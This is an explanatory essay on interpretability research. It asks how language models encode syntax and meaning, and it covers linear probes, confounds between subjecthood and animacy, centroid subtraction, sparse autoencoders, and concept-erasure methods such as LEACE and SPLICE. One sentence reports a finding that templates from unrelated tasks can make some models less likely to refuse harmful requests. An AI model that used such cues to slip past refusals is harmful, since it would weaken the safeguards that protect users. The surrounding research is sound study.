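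Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible, because most of its links join neighbouring words. If so, this is the same problem as the tilt towards animacy, because using distance lowers the probe's average loss on ordinary sentences but causes errors on the exceptions. They also mention that the models may encode distant links less faithfully, or in a way that a linear probe can't recover. The probes still found far more links than a baseline based on distance alone, so distance can't account for everything the probes detect.

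A word's predictability in context had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes should handle nonsensical sentences better than long-distance links. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's results make me doubt that the probes would handle nonsensical sentences well. An unexpected word in real text still has a familiar meaning, unlike an invented word.

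### Training on data without the correlation

The most direct remedy is to change the training data. If half the subjects and half the objects in our example were animate, the best weights would be 0.5 for the subjecthood axis and zero for the animacy axis. We can also reverse the correlation, so that subjects are usually inanimate. A probe that depends on animacy will then learn the wrong rule and do badly on ordinary nouns.

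In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a reversal like this to separate a sentence's grammaticality from its probability. Language models usually give grammatical sentences higher probabilities, so a probe for grammaticality might detect only how likely a sentence is. Li and Kim tested 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their very simple probe computes the average vector for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then classifies new sentences along the direction from one average to the other.

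For the reversed condition, they trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taking each from the extreme fifth of the probability range, and tested it on a different dataset. Its accuracy was at most 3.2 percentage points lower in any model than that of a probe trained on sentences chosen without regard to probability, and in some models it was higher.

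This is strong evidence against the explanation from probability, because a probe built from averages does not correct for correlated properties. In our example, the average subject and the average object differ by 2 on the first axis and by 1.6 on the second, so the probe's direction is proportional to (1, 0.8), which is more tilted than that of the best linear probe. Reversing the correlation changes the direction to (1, −0.8), and accuracy on ordinary nouns falls from 88% to 60%. Li and Kim found no comparable drop, but their probes had less accuracy to lose. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes were right for only about 67% of English sentences on average, where guessing gives 50%.

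Li and Kim also tested alternative explanations other than probability. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost an average of 1.1 points when tested on implausible ones. Probes trained and tested on the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical did not detect the error, as expected. But grammaticality probes also distinguished sentences that differed in properties such as truth or plausibility in 11% of tests, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical contrasts.

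To find out how much the shared part mattered, Li and Kim removed it from the probe. If θ is the direction for grammaticality and φ is the direction for a property such as plausibility, the corrected direction is:

θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

This subtracts the part of θ that points along φ. In our example, if θ is (1, 0.8) and φ is (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), which ignores the second axis. The corrected probes worked about as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of other grammaticality probes, accuracy fell to chance, confirming that the method can remove a signal. They conclude that the probes detect a mixture dominated by grammaticality.

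### Predicting activations from properties

All these probes predict a property from activations. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* instead predicts the activations from a list of properties. Neuroscientists already use this method on brain recordings.

In our example, a regression that predicts the animacy axis (x₂) from both subjecthood (Z₁) and animacy (Z₂) gives subjecthood a weight of zero, because subjecthood is related to that axis only through its correlation with animacy. The two labels together leave 50% of the variance in the vector unexplained, all of it noise. Without the subjecthood label, the unexplained share rises to 59%, because the animacy label can only partly replace it. If both axes stored animacy, removing the subjecthood label would make no difference. The rise in unexplained variance therefore measures what one property contributes beyond the others on the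 list.

*Beyond Decodability* applies this to about 180,000 word and subword vectors from BERT. The lexical features are 100-number vectors that represent each word without its context. The syntactic features include the word's part of speech, the type of its link to the rest of the sentence, and its depth in the tree. A ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) predicts BERT's activations from all of these features. The researchers then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and compare how much variance the two regressions leave unexplained on new data.

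In every layer, removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic ones. But removing the syntactic features also increased it, even with the lexical features in place. The researchers conclude that word identity can't fully explain why probes recover syntax from BERT.

I think this conclusion is probably right, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it seems to. The syntactic group also includes the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so some of syntax's apparent contribution may come from position. The word vectors also don't fully capture word identity, so a part-of-speech label could help the regression by adding information about the word that the vectors leave out, even if BERT computed nothing about the sentence's structure.

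Another weakness of the comparison between the two groups is that part of the lexical features' advantage comes from having more numbers to predict with. When the researchers compressed the 100 lexical numbers to 25 in a test on a speech model, the lexical features kept only about 57% of their contribution.

A probe can decode a property that explains very little of the variance in a network's activations. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with some success, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance there. The information could still matter to the network, because a later layer can amplify a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

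### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

If probes measured the syntactic knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and also tested the models on BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of similar sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

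None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy on BLiMP (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.998). With only 32 models, the test could easily miss a weak relationship. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at individual sentences, using difficult items where a single link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, should determine the answer. In three of four test sets, for most models, either the probe found the link and the model got the item wrong, or the reverse, in 40–60% of cases. If the two were unrelated and each succeeded half the time, this would happen in 50% of cases.

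In one apparent exception, two of the probes predicted performance on words like "themselves", which must match an earlier noun. But Agarwal and colleagues had also trained a control probe to recover similarities in meaning between words with the same part of speech. Although this probe had nothing to do with syntax, it predicted performance on a different grammatical test, with irregular word forms. With so many tests, an isolated correlation is weak evidence that the models rely on the syntax a probe finds.

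*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers, found a similar mismatch. Models do better on purely formal patterns, such as agreement, than on those that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, but probes do about equally well on both. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though this figure may be inflated because positive results are easier to publish.

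### Why no probe can show use

A probe can provide good evidence that a layer encodes a property separately from a known correlate, given the right controls and enough exceptions to the correlation. But, as Barez and colleagues point out, it can't show that the network uses the property, because the probe's result doesn't depend on what the later layers do.

Showing use requires an intervention, and only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed included one.

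## How do language models encode syntax and meaning when the two vary independently, and when they go together?

Besides reading an activation vector, researchers can remove part of it and test what remains. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did this with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model with 671 billion parameters. In the sentences they used, structure and meaning varied almost independently, so a method meant to find one could not easily succeed by detecting the other.

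### Removing structure or meaning from a vector

Acevedo and colleagues defined a sentence's structure as its sequence of parts of speech, or template. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template but unrelated meanings. They used other language models to help collect 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 templates. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same template and a different meaning, a paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into six languages. Word overlap between a sentence and its syntax twin averaged only about 10%.

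To isolate what a template contributes to the activations, they averaged the vectors of all the twins that share it. The twins differ in meaning, so the effects of meaning on the vectors should mostly cancel, leaving a "syntax centroid", S. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's six translations gives its "semantic centroid", T, because the translations keep the meaning but change the words and grammar. Neither average includes the original sentence.

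The researchers then subtracted the part of a sentence's vector that points along a centroid. Li and Kim corrected their probes with the same kind of subtraction.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, the first for structure and the second for meaning. If a sentence has the vector (2, 3) and its twins have (2, 1) and (2, −1), the twins' average, S, is (2, 0). Subtracting S from the sentence's vector leaves (0, 3), which contains only the meaning.

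Two tests measured the effect on DeepSeek-V3's real vectors. The first used a linear classifier to predict the sentence's template. The second ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to the sentence and checked whether the correct one was in the top three. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Part removed from the vector | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
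|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random template's syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing structure made the classifier fail almost completely, but paraphrase recall rose slightly. Recall probably rose because the paraphrases have different structures from the originals, so the structural part of the vector only makes matching harder. Removing meaning lowered recall and left template accuracy unchanged. Removing the wrong centroid had little effect, so the losses don't come from general damage to the vectors. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, showed the same pattern, with template accuracy falling to 0.01 in both after structure was removed.

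Each figure is the best result from any layer, in a single run. This makes the fall to 0.10 more convincing, because no layer did better. But it makes the unchanged 0.85 less informative, because removing meaning could have lowered template accuracy in other layers. The semantic centroid also captures only part of the meaning, since recall of the correct paraphrase in the top three is still 0.66, while guessing would give about 0.002.

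The fall to 0.10 also doesn't show that the information about templates is gone, because Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on intact vectors, and a new classifier might do better on the edited ones. The subtraction can itself leave a trace of the template, because it makes the vector exactly perpendicular to its own template's centroid but generally not to the other 95. A decoder that had all the centroids could therefore look for the one whose dot product with the vector is zero.

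### An asymmetry between structure and meaning

Acevedo and colleagues also found the closest other original to each original sentence and checked whether the twins of those two sentences were close to each other. They ranked the neighbour's twin by its closeness to the first sentence's twin, then converted the average rank into a score that is 0 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and 1 if they match. With 2,098 sentences, a score of 0.7 means an average rank of about 315. The same measure works for paraphrases.

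When the researchers joined the vectors of each sentence's last few tokens (words or word fragments) end to end, the score for twins was above 0.7 in every layer, and removing semantic centroids hardly changed it. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers and highest in the middle ones. Removing syntax centroids lowered it, especially in the middle layers. By this measure, removing syntactic information disrupts the encoding of meaning more than the reverse.

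The researchers suggest that removing structure also removes details that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. They think the asymmetry is compatible with the view that syntax is an autonomous part of language.

The templates themselves may also fix some of the meaning. "We must carefully observe the rules", "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share a template, and all three concern what somebody can or must do to several things. Averaging wouldn't cancel this shared meaning, so the syntax centroid would contain some of it, and removing the centroid would make paraphrases harder to match. The asymmetry would then come partly from the choice of sentences. It also conflicts with the other test, in which removing syntax centroids improved paraphrase recall.

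The paraphrase tests don't require much understanding of a sentence, because a vector that recorded only the topics "rules" and "care" could probably pick out "The rules must be followed with care" from the other paraphrases. Denning and colleagues made a harder comparison, because "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" use the same words. The hidden units of their four models mainly reflected syntax, whereas people's similarity ratings reflected who saved whom. The semantic centroids in DeepSeek-V3 may therefore capture what a sentence is about better than who did what.

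The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of DeepSeek-V3's vectors. The rest could include aspects of syntax and meaning that averaging misses, as well as other kinds of information. Acevedo and colleagues show that a decoder can separate much of the information about structure and meaning. However, they did not edit the activations while the model was generating text, so their results don't meet Harding's use criterion, which requires a change in what the model does.

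### The same neurons, different directions

After the researchers subtracted the average vector of all sentences, a sentence's syntax and semantic centroids had an average cosine similarity of 0.1 (standard deviation 0.1). If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, removing one takes away only 1% of the squared length of a vector along the other, which helps explain why the edits were so selective.

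In a space with 5,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.1 therefore suggests slightly more overlap than chance would produce, rather than an unusually strict separation. This experiment also has no single "syntax direction", since each of the 96 templates has its own.

A network can encode two properties along separate directions that share the same neurons, as in the rotated two-unit code for number and sentiment. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for a similar arrangement in real language models. They searched for a transformation of the activations that would put structure in one block of numbers and meaning in another. The most restrictive kind of transformation could only sort the existing neurons into blocks. The next could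 also rotate the activation space, and the least restrictive could apply any invertible linear map, within a limit on how much it distorted the space.

They tested the blocks on new sentences. The structure block should place a sentence near others with the same template, and the meaning block should place it near its paraphrase. The scores below come from one model and show how much worse the wrong block did than the right one:

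| Permitted transformation | Finding the same structure | Finding the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A score of 0.33 means that the meaning block found sentences with the same structure two-thirds as often as the structure block did. After a rotation, it did so only 15% as often. Rotation therefore largely separated structure from meaning, which sorting neurons had not done. Individual neurons mix information about the two, but that information mostly lies along different directions.

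The evidence for language models, including DeepSeek-V3, concerns what a decoder can retrieve. Saha and colleagues also tested behaviour in small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing rotated blocks impaired one task while sparing the other, but disabling selected neurons did not. They propose a similar behavioural test as the next step for language models.

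### Sentence templates that go with topics

Sentence structure and topic are often correlated in ordinary text. Recipes, for example, contain far more commands than encyclopedia entries do. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created an extreme version of this correlation to see what language models would learn from it.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples that linked pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech, so the sequence was a perfect cue to the type of relation. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, which doesn't show that the sentence is about geography.

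The researchers then asked the models to complete the pairs, using either the usual template or one from a different type of relation. They also varied the wording, by substituting synonyms, antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech, or by paraphrasing the sentence with a new structure. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy with wording based on the usual template, and the second is the accuracy with wording based on another relation's template:

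| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

Using the wrong template roughly halved accuracy in the first two rows, although the facts were the same. Replacing words with antonyms while keeping the usual template hardly changed accuracy.

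All three models did better with a paraphrase whose structure was new than with the exact wording of a familiar but wrong template (0.84 versus 0.40 for the largest model), so unfamiliar phrasing can't fully explain the drop. The wrong template seems to have misled the models, presumably because they had learned to associate it with a different type of answer.

Shaib and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which a model answers the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France". This isn't typical of their experiment, where accuracy with random words was at most 0.27, so the right sequence of parts of speech usually wasn't enough to produce the expected answer.

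Tests on existing models are harder to interpret. When the researchers used synonyms in prompts that asked for the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 on one group of templates and 0.48 on the other, and GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36. But they had grouped the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model will probably do better on close variants of prompts it got right than of prompts it got wrong, so some gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between template and topic. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these templates. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because the researchers created the correlation themselves.

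The practical consequences may go beyond wrong answers, since the researchers also found that templates from unrelated tasks could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

These experiments measured outputs, which at least two internal arrangements could explain. Fine-tuning might have merged template and topic into one direction, or it might have left them in separate directions and trained later layers to use the template when choosing an answer. The second possibility resembles the system that chose between "who" and "which" based on subjecthood, even though its input vector also had a unit for animacy.

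### Subjects and animate nouns in BERT

A similar question remains open for multilingual BERT. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that being animate raised a noun's probability of being labelled a subject by 16%. They also tested their classifiers on the subjects of passive sentences, which they had left out of the training data. The classifiers separated ordinary subjects from objects well but gave ambiguous results for passive subjects. The researchers concluded that multilingual BERT does not encode subjecthood purely syntactically.

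Separate directions could produce the same results. The tilted probe labelled 91% of animate subjects as subjects but only 64% of inanimate ones, even though its layer stored subjecthood and animacy on different axes with no overlap. That 27-point gap is larger than the 16% effect in multilingual BERT. Similarly, the subjects of active sentences are usually agents, so a classifier trained on them could learn to rely partly on agency, which would make passive subjects hard to classify.

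Classifiers trained on one language also worked on the others, with an average accuracy of about 83%, so multilingual BERT must represent subjects and objects similarly across languages. Animacy could still influence the classifiers, because subjects tend to be animate in many languages.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) held the grammar fixed and varied only animacy, using pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Both are passive and have the same structure, but the first is more likely to continue with a person and the second with a thing.

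The researchers copied activations from one run into the other to find which connections between the model's components carried the difference. In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the connections were enough to restore 85% of the effect. Three other models needed 7–13%. The most important components ranged from the first layer to the middle and late layers. The sets of connections transferred only partly to other tasks involving animacy.

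These models therefore process animacy in a way that affects their predictions even when grammatical structure stays the same, so this processing can't be merely a by-product of encoding subjecthood. But the experiment concerns the animacy of the next noun, which the model hasn't yet seen, and it doesn't measure the angle between the directions for animacy and subjecthood.

Punzo and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Li and others, who identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive sentences. Through such heads, a semantic property can influence a syntactic choice even if the two don't share a direction.

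### Why training might merge correlated properties

Small artificial networks show when merging might be worthwhile. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of properties into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Some of the properties came in pairs that were always present or absent together.

The networks kept the members of a pair at right angles when they could. This makes sense because interference between two properties does the most harm when they often occur together. With three pairs in two dimensions, right angles were impossible for every pair, and the networks put each pair's members side by side. They merged a pair into one direction only when the properties were common. No pairs merged when each property was present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when each was present in 25–50%.

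The 1,000 nouns, with each property again coded as 1 or −1, illustrate what a network gains by merging. Suppose a layer has room for only one number. If it stores subjecthood alone, the correlation of 0.8 lets the best linear guess about animacy explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in animacy. The number then captures 82% of the variance in the two properties together. A better choice is to store their sum, scaled to keep its direction at length 1:

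(subjecthood + animacy) / √2

The sum captures (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variance. Its value is 1.41 for animate subjects, −1.41 for inanimate objects and 0 for the 100 exceptions. It carries 0.9 bits about each property, and the only information it loses is whether an exception is an inanimate subject or an animate object. If the properties were independent, the sum would capture only 50% of the variance, the same as storing one property alone. Merging two properties therefore loses little information when they are strongly correlated.

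A decoder can still tell two properties apart when their directions overlap, but not when they have merged into one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains why training might favour overlap even when merging isn't necessary. In its networks, which stored 10,000 words, the directions for related words formed clear clusters with only 200 dimensions, and the clusters faded at 800. Adding weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that is common in language models, brought the clusters back.

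A network that keeps every word distinct and filters out the interference needs a direction of about length 1 for each word, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If related words raise each other's readings, the total can be close to the number of dimensions instead. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, this reduces the total by a factor of ten.

How a large language model will represent subjecthood and animacy is hard to predict from these results. Both properties are common in text, which favours merging them. But the model has thousands of dimensions, and it needs the exceptions to predict words such as "who" and "which" correctly. The toy networks only had to reconstruct a fixed list of properties, so their task didn't make some exceptions more important than others.

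### When the tool does the mixing

Researchers often search for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a long list of units called latents, using only a few at a time. Each latent has a direction, and researchers don't have to choose or label the properties beforehand. If a latent responded to both subjecthood and animacy, a researcher might conclude that the model had merged the two properties.

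Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that the autoencoder itself can mix two properties in one latent. They stored two properties at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with a single latent. When the properties were independent, the latent learned only the first. They then made the second property more likely when the first was present (20% against 10%). The latent's direction then included part of the second property's direction, unless the penalty for using latents was strong. When they reversed the percentages, the second property's direction was included with a negative sign. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both properties.

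The model's own directions did not change, but the latent mixes the two properties because it can reduce the average reconstruction error by covering a little of both, much as the sum of subjecthood and animacy captures more variance than subjecthood alone.

The correct directions in a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for the problem indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of other properties, the new latents should take over some of those parts, and the old directions should shift as a result. At every width they tried on Gemma-2-2b, from 128 to 65,536 latents, they found more of this shift than random directions would produce. The problem was much worse in narrow autoencoders.

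Widening an autoencoder may not be enough to stop it from mixing correlated properties. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that mixing also occurs when the autoencoder is allowed too few active latents at a time, even if the properties are orthogonal. The latent for one property then includes part of the other if the two are positively correlated, and subtracts part of it if they are negatively correlated.

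It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On the synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), strengthening the correlations between properties had a smaller effect on autoencoders than increasing superposition. Stronger correlations also improved reconstruction for most types of autoencoder, which fits the idea that autoencoders use correlations by mixing properties. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

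### Sharing a vector and sharing a direction

Two properties share a vector if the same list of activations carries information about both. They share a direction if moving the vector along one line changes both. Template and meaning share a vector in DeepSeek-V3, but the low cosine between their centroids is evidence that they don't share a direction. The measurement would have been misleading if template and meaning had been correlated in the sentences tested.

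Suppose a layer stores subjecthood along a direction u and animacy along a direction v, both of length 1. A noun's vector is u or −u, depending on its role, plus v or −v, depending on its animacy. Among the 1,000 nouns, 90% of subjects are animate, so the average vector for subjects is u + 0.8v. The average for animate nouns is 0.8u + v. Even if u and v are at right angles, the cosine between these averages is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98.

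Now take deconfounded data, in which half of the subjects and half of the objects are animate. The effects of animacy cancel in the average for subjects, which leaves u, and the average for animate nouns is v. The table compares three ways in which the layer might store the properties:

| How the layer stores them | Cosine on the 1,000 nouns | Cosine on deconfounded data |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 0.98 | 0 |
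| Overlapping by 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Merged into one direction | 1 | 1 |

On the correlated nouns, all three arrangements look like a shared direction. We can tell them apart only with the deconfounded data, where the two properties vary independently, and this works even if the network learned from text in which subjects were usually animate. The two properties were nearly independent in Acevedo and colleagues' sentences, so their cosine of 0.1 is informative. The evidence on templates and topics, and on subjecthood and animacy, doesn't include a test on deconfounded data, so it is compatible with either merged directions or separate directions that a classifier, or the model itself, has learned to use as cues for each other.

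## Can one property be changed in a vector without disturbing another?

To test whether a network uses a vector's information about a property, researchers have to change that information without changing the rest of the vector. Harding illustrates the difficulty with an example in which BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Its activations may represent "man" as singular, "children" as plural, and the grammatical links that make "man" the subject.

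Suppose a researcher edits the vector so that a probe can no longer read the number of the nouns, and BERT then gives "waves" and "wave" about the same probability. This could be because BERT was using number, but the edit may also have scrambled the grammatical links. If the vector still showed that one noun was singular and the other plural, but no longer showed which was the subject, the two verb forms would also come out about equal. The researcher can't tell from the output alone which explanation is right.

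### Conditions on an edit

Harding therefore judges an edit by its effect on probes. Let a(h) be the edited vector, g a probe for the property Z, and g_Y a probe for some other property Y. Each condition below must hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the downstream system.

| Condition | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), so the probe becomes less certain about Z | An edit that misses the information the downstream system reads |
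| Control | KL(g_Y(h)‖g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0, so predictions about Y stay almost the same | An edit that affects the output by damaging Y |
| Modify | KL(q‖g(a(h))) < KL(q‖g(h)), so predictions about Z move towards chosen probabilities q | An edit that fails to move Z towards the intended label |

Suppose a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.7 raises the entropy to 0.88 bits and meets the ablate condition. If an edit instead lowers it to 0.05, the probability of "plural" becomes 0.95, so the entropy is still 0.29 bits and the ablate condition is not met. This edit does meet the modify condition with "plural" as the target, because the divergence from the target falls from 4.3 bits to 0.07.

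An ablate intervention meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. Harding's use criterion requires such an intervention to make the output worse in an expected way. Suppose Z is grammatical number, and the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the intervention. A change to 50% each would suggest that the model was using information about number. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not suggest this, even if it made the output worse, because the singular verb would still have a probability of 99%.

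A modify intervention must also meet the control condition for every other property. When its target is the true label, it tests for misrepresentation. For example, in "John danced waltzes across the room", the intervention would move the probes' predictions for "waltzes" towards "noun". If BERT rejected the sentence because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, it should then give "grammatical" a higher probability.

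Nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding suggests controlling for the ones that appear in plausible explanations of the output, keeping the edit small, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

### Collateral damage and leftover information

Editing one property in a vector can cause collateral damage, an unintended change to information about another property. Suppose a layer stores two uncorrelated properties along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the downstream system reads each one by taking the dot product with its direction. For the vector (2, 1), the second reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Removing the component along the first direction leaves (0, 1), and the second reading falls to 0.8. The damage comes from the overlap between the directions, so it would occur in any data.

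Whether changing one property disturbs another also depends on the decoder. A downstream system that read the second property with the vector (0, 1.25) would get 1.25 before and after the edit, because it ignores the first number. We therefore can't tell from the two storage directions alone whether an edit will affect what the network does.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate how much a linear edit must stretch vectors to avoid this damage. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of ρ, an edit that removes one and preserves the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. If the directions are identical or opposite, no such edit exists.

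They also trained small networks to compress 16 independent properties into four numbers, with two properties, A and B, fixed in opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the average squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

Leftover information is information about the target property that remains after the edit. In a noise-free version of the 1,000-noun example, subjecthood is on the first axis and animacy is on the second. Removing the first axis leaves the animacy axis untouched, so there is no collateral damage. But the two properties agree for 90% of the nouns, so a probe can still guess subjecthood from animacy with 90% accuracy. On deconfounded data, the probe's accuracy would be 50%.

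Removing this leftover information would also remove some information about animacy, because in these data any vector with complete information about animacy also carries some about subjecthood. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the edit. Stopping a program that screens job applications from using gender may require removing everything that predicts gender. A test of whether a network uses its subjecthood axis should remove only that axis, though the network might then use animacy instead.

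### Swapping activations between matched inputs

The simplest edit replaces a vector with one from another input. A researcher runs BERT on "The man with the children ___ at us" and on "The men with the children ___ at us", saves the vector at the gap from the second run, and inserts it at the same place in the first. If BERT now gives "wave" a higher probability than "waves", something in that vector affects the verb's form. The method needs no probe, and the network itself produced the inserted vector.

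Harding points out that to count this as a modify intervention, the researcher has to assume that the second vector represents number correctly and everything else in the same way as the first. Using sentences that differ only in number doesn't guarantee this, since networks sometimes give different outputs for inputs that people can't tell apart. Outside simple examples, it is also hard to find two sentences that differ in only one property.

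Swapping is especially unsuitable for explaining errors. To find out whether BERT misrepresents "waltzes" in a sentence, we need to know what it would do if it represented the word correctly in that sentence. Swapping in a vector from another sentence shows only what BERT does when it represents the word as it did in the other sentence.

### Projection and gradient edits

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes a property with a series of linear probes. For a property with two labels, it works as follows:

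1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict the property.
2. Subtract from each vector the part that points along w, as Acevedo and colleagues did with their centroids.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

If subjecthood and animacy are correlated and their axes are noisy, the best probe for subjecthood also uses the animacy axis, so the first subtraction removes some of the animacy information too. The remaining direction still carries a little linear information about subjecthood. A second round removes that direction, which leaves every vector at (0, 0) with no information about animacy. A real layer has many more dimensions, so it would lose a smaller share of its information.

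Harding objects that INLP can leave behind information that non-linear probes recover, so it may not meet even the ablate condition. INLP is also stronger than necessary, because the condition requires only that probes become less certain, while INLP maximizes the linear probe's uncertainty. It can also violate the control condition whenever the weights of probes for different properties overlap.

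A related method, AlterRep, uses the same probes but pushes the vector to the other side of each probe's boundary. If the vector is (2, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, 0), INLP produces (0, 1) and a full-strength AlterRep edit produces (−2, 1). The AlterRep edit changes the first property's label, but it also lowers the reading of a second property with direction (0.6, 0.8) from 2.0 to −0.4, a bigger drop than INLP causes. An edit with a tenth of the strength produces (−0.2, 1), which still crosses the boundary but lowers the reading only to 0.68.

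Gradient edits also work with non-linear probes. The researcher chooses a target label, calculates how the probe's loss for that label depends on each number in the vector, and moves the vector a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The researcher repeats this step as often as necessary, keeping the probe and the network fixed. If the target were equal probabilities for all labels, the edit would remove information instead of changing the label.

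Nothing in this procedure protects other properties, so Harding proposes adding a penalty for each one:

loss = CE(target, g(h)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h))

Here h₀ is the original vector, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and λ_Y sets how strongly to protect property Y. In our example, a strong penalty moves the vector from (2, 1) to (0, 2.5) instead of (0, 1). The first reading still falls to 0, but the second stays at 2.0, because 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. The vector moves 2.5 instead of 2, which is again a factor of 1.25. The penalty protects only properties for which the researcher has a probe.

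### Erasing one property while keeping another

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from 2023, achieves INLP's goal in a single step. It makes the covariance between the activations and the property zero, which ensures that no linear probe can have a lower average loss than a constant guess. Among the linear edits that do this (allowing for an added constant), LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For a property with two labels, the edited vector is:

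h − σ(σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

The vector σ contains the covariance of each activation with the property, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and μ is their average. For the noise-free nouns, σ is (1, 0.8), and LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁).

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLICE, also keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen second property exactly as it was. The table shows both methods erasing subjecthood, with SPLICE preserving the covariance with animacy:

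| Noun | How many | Original | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate subject | 450 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Inanimate subject | 50 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) | (−4, −5) |
| Animate object | 50 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) | (4, 5) |
| Inanimate object | 450 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (−0.44, −0.56) |

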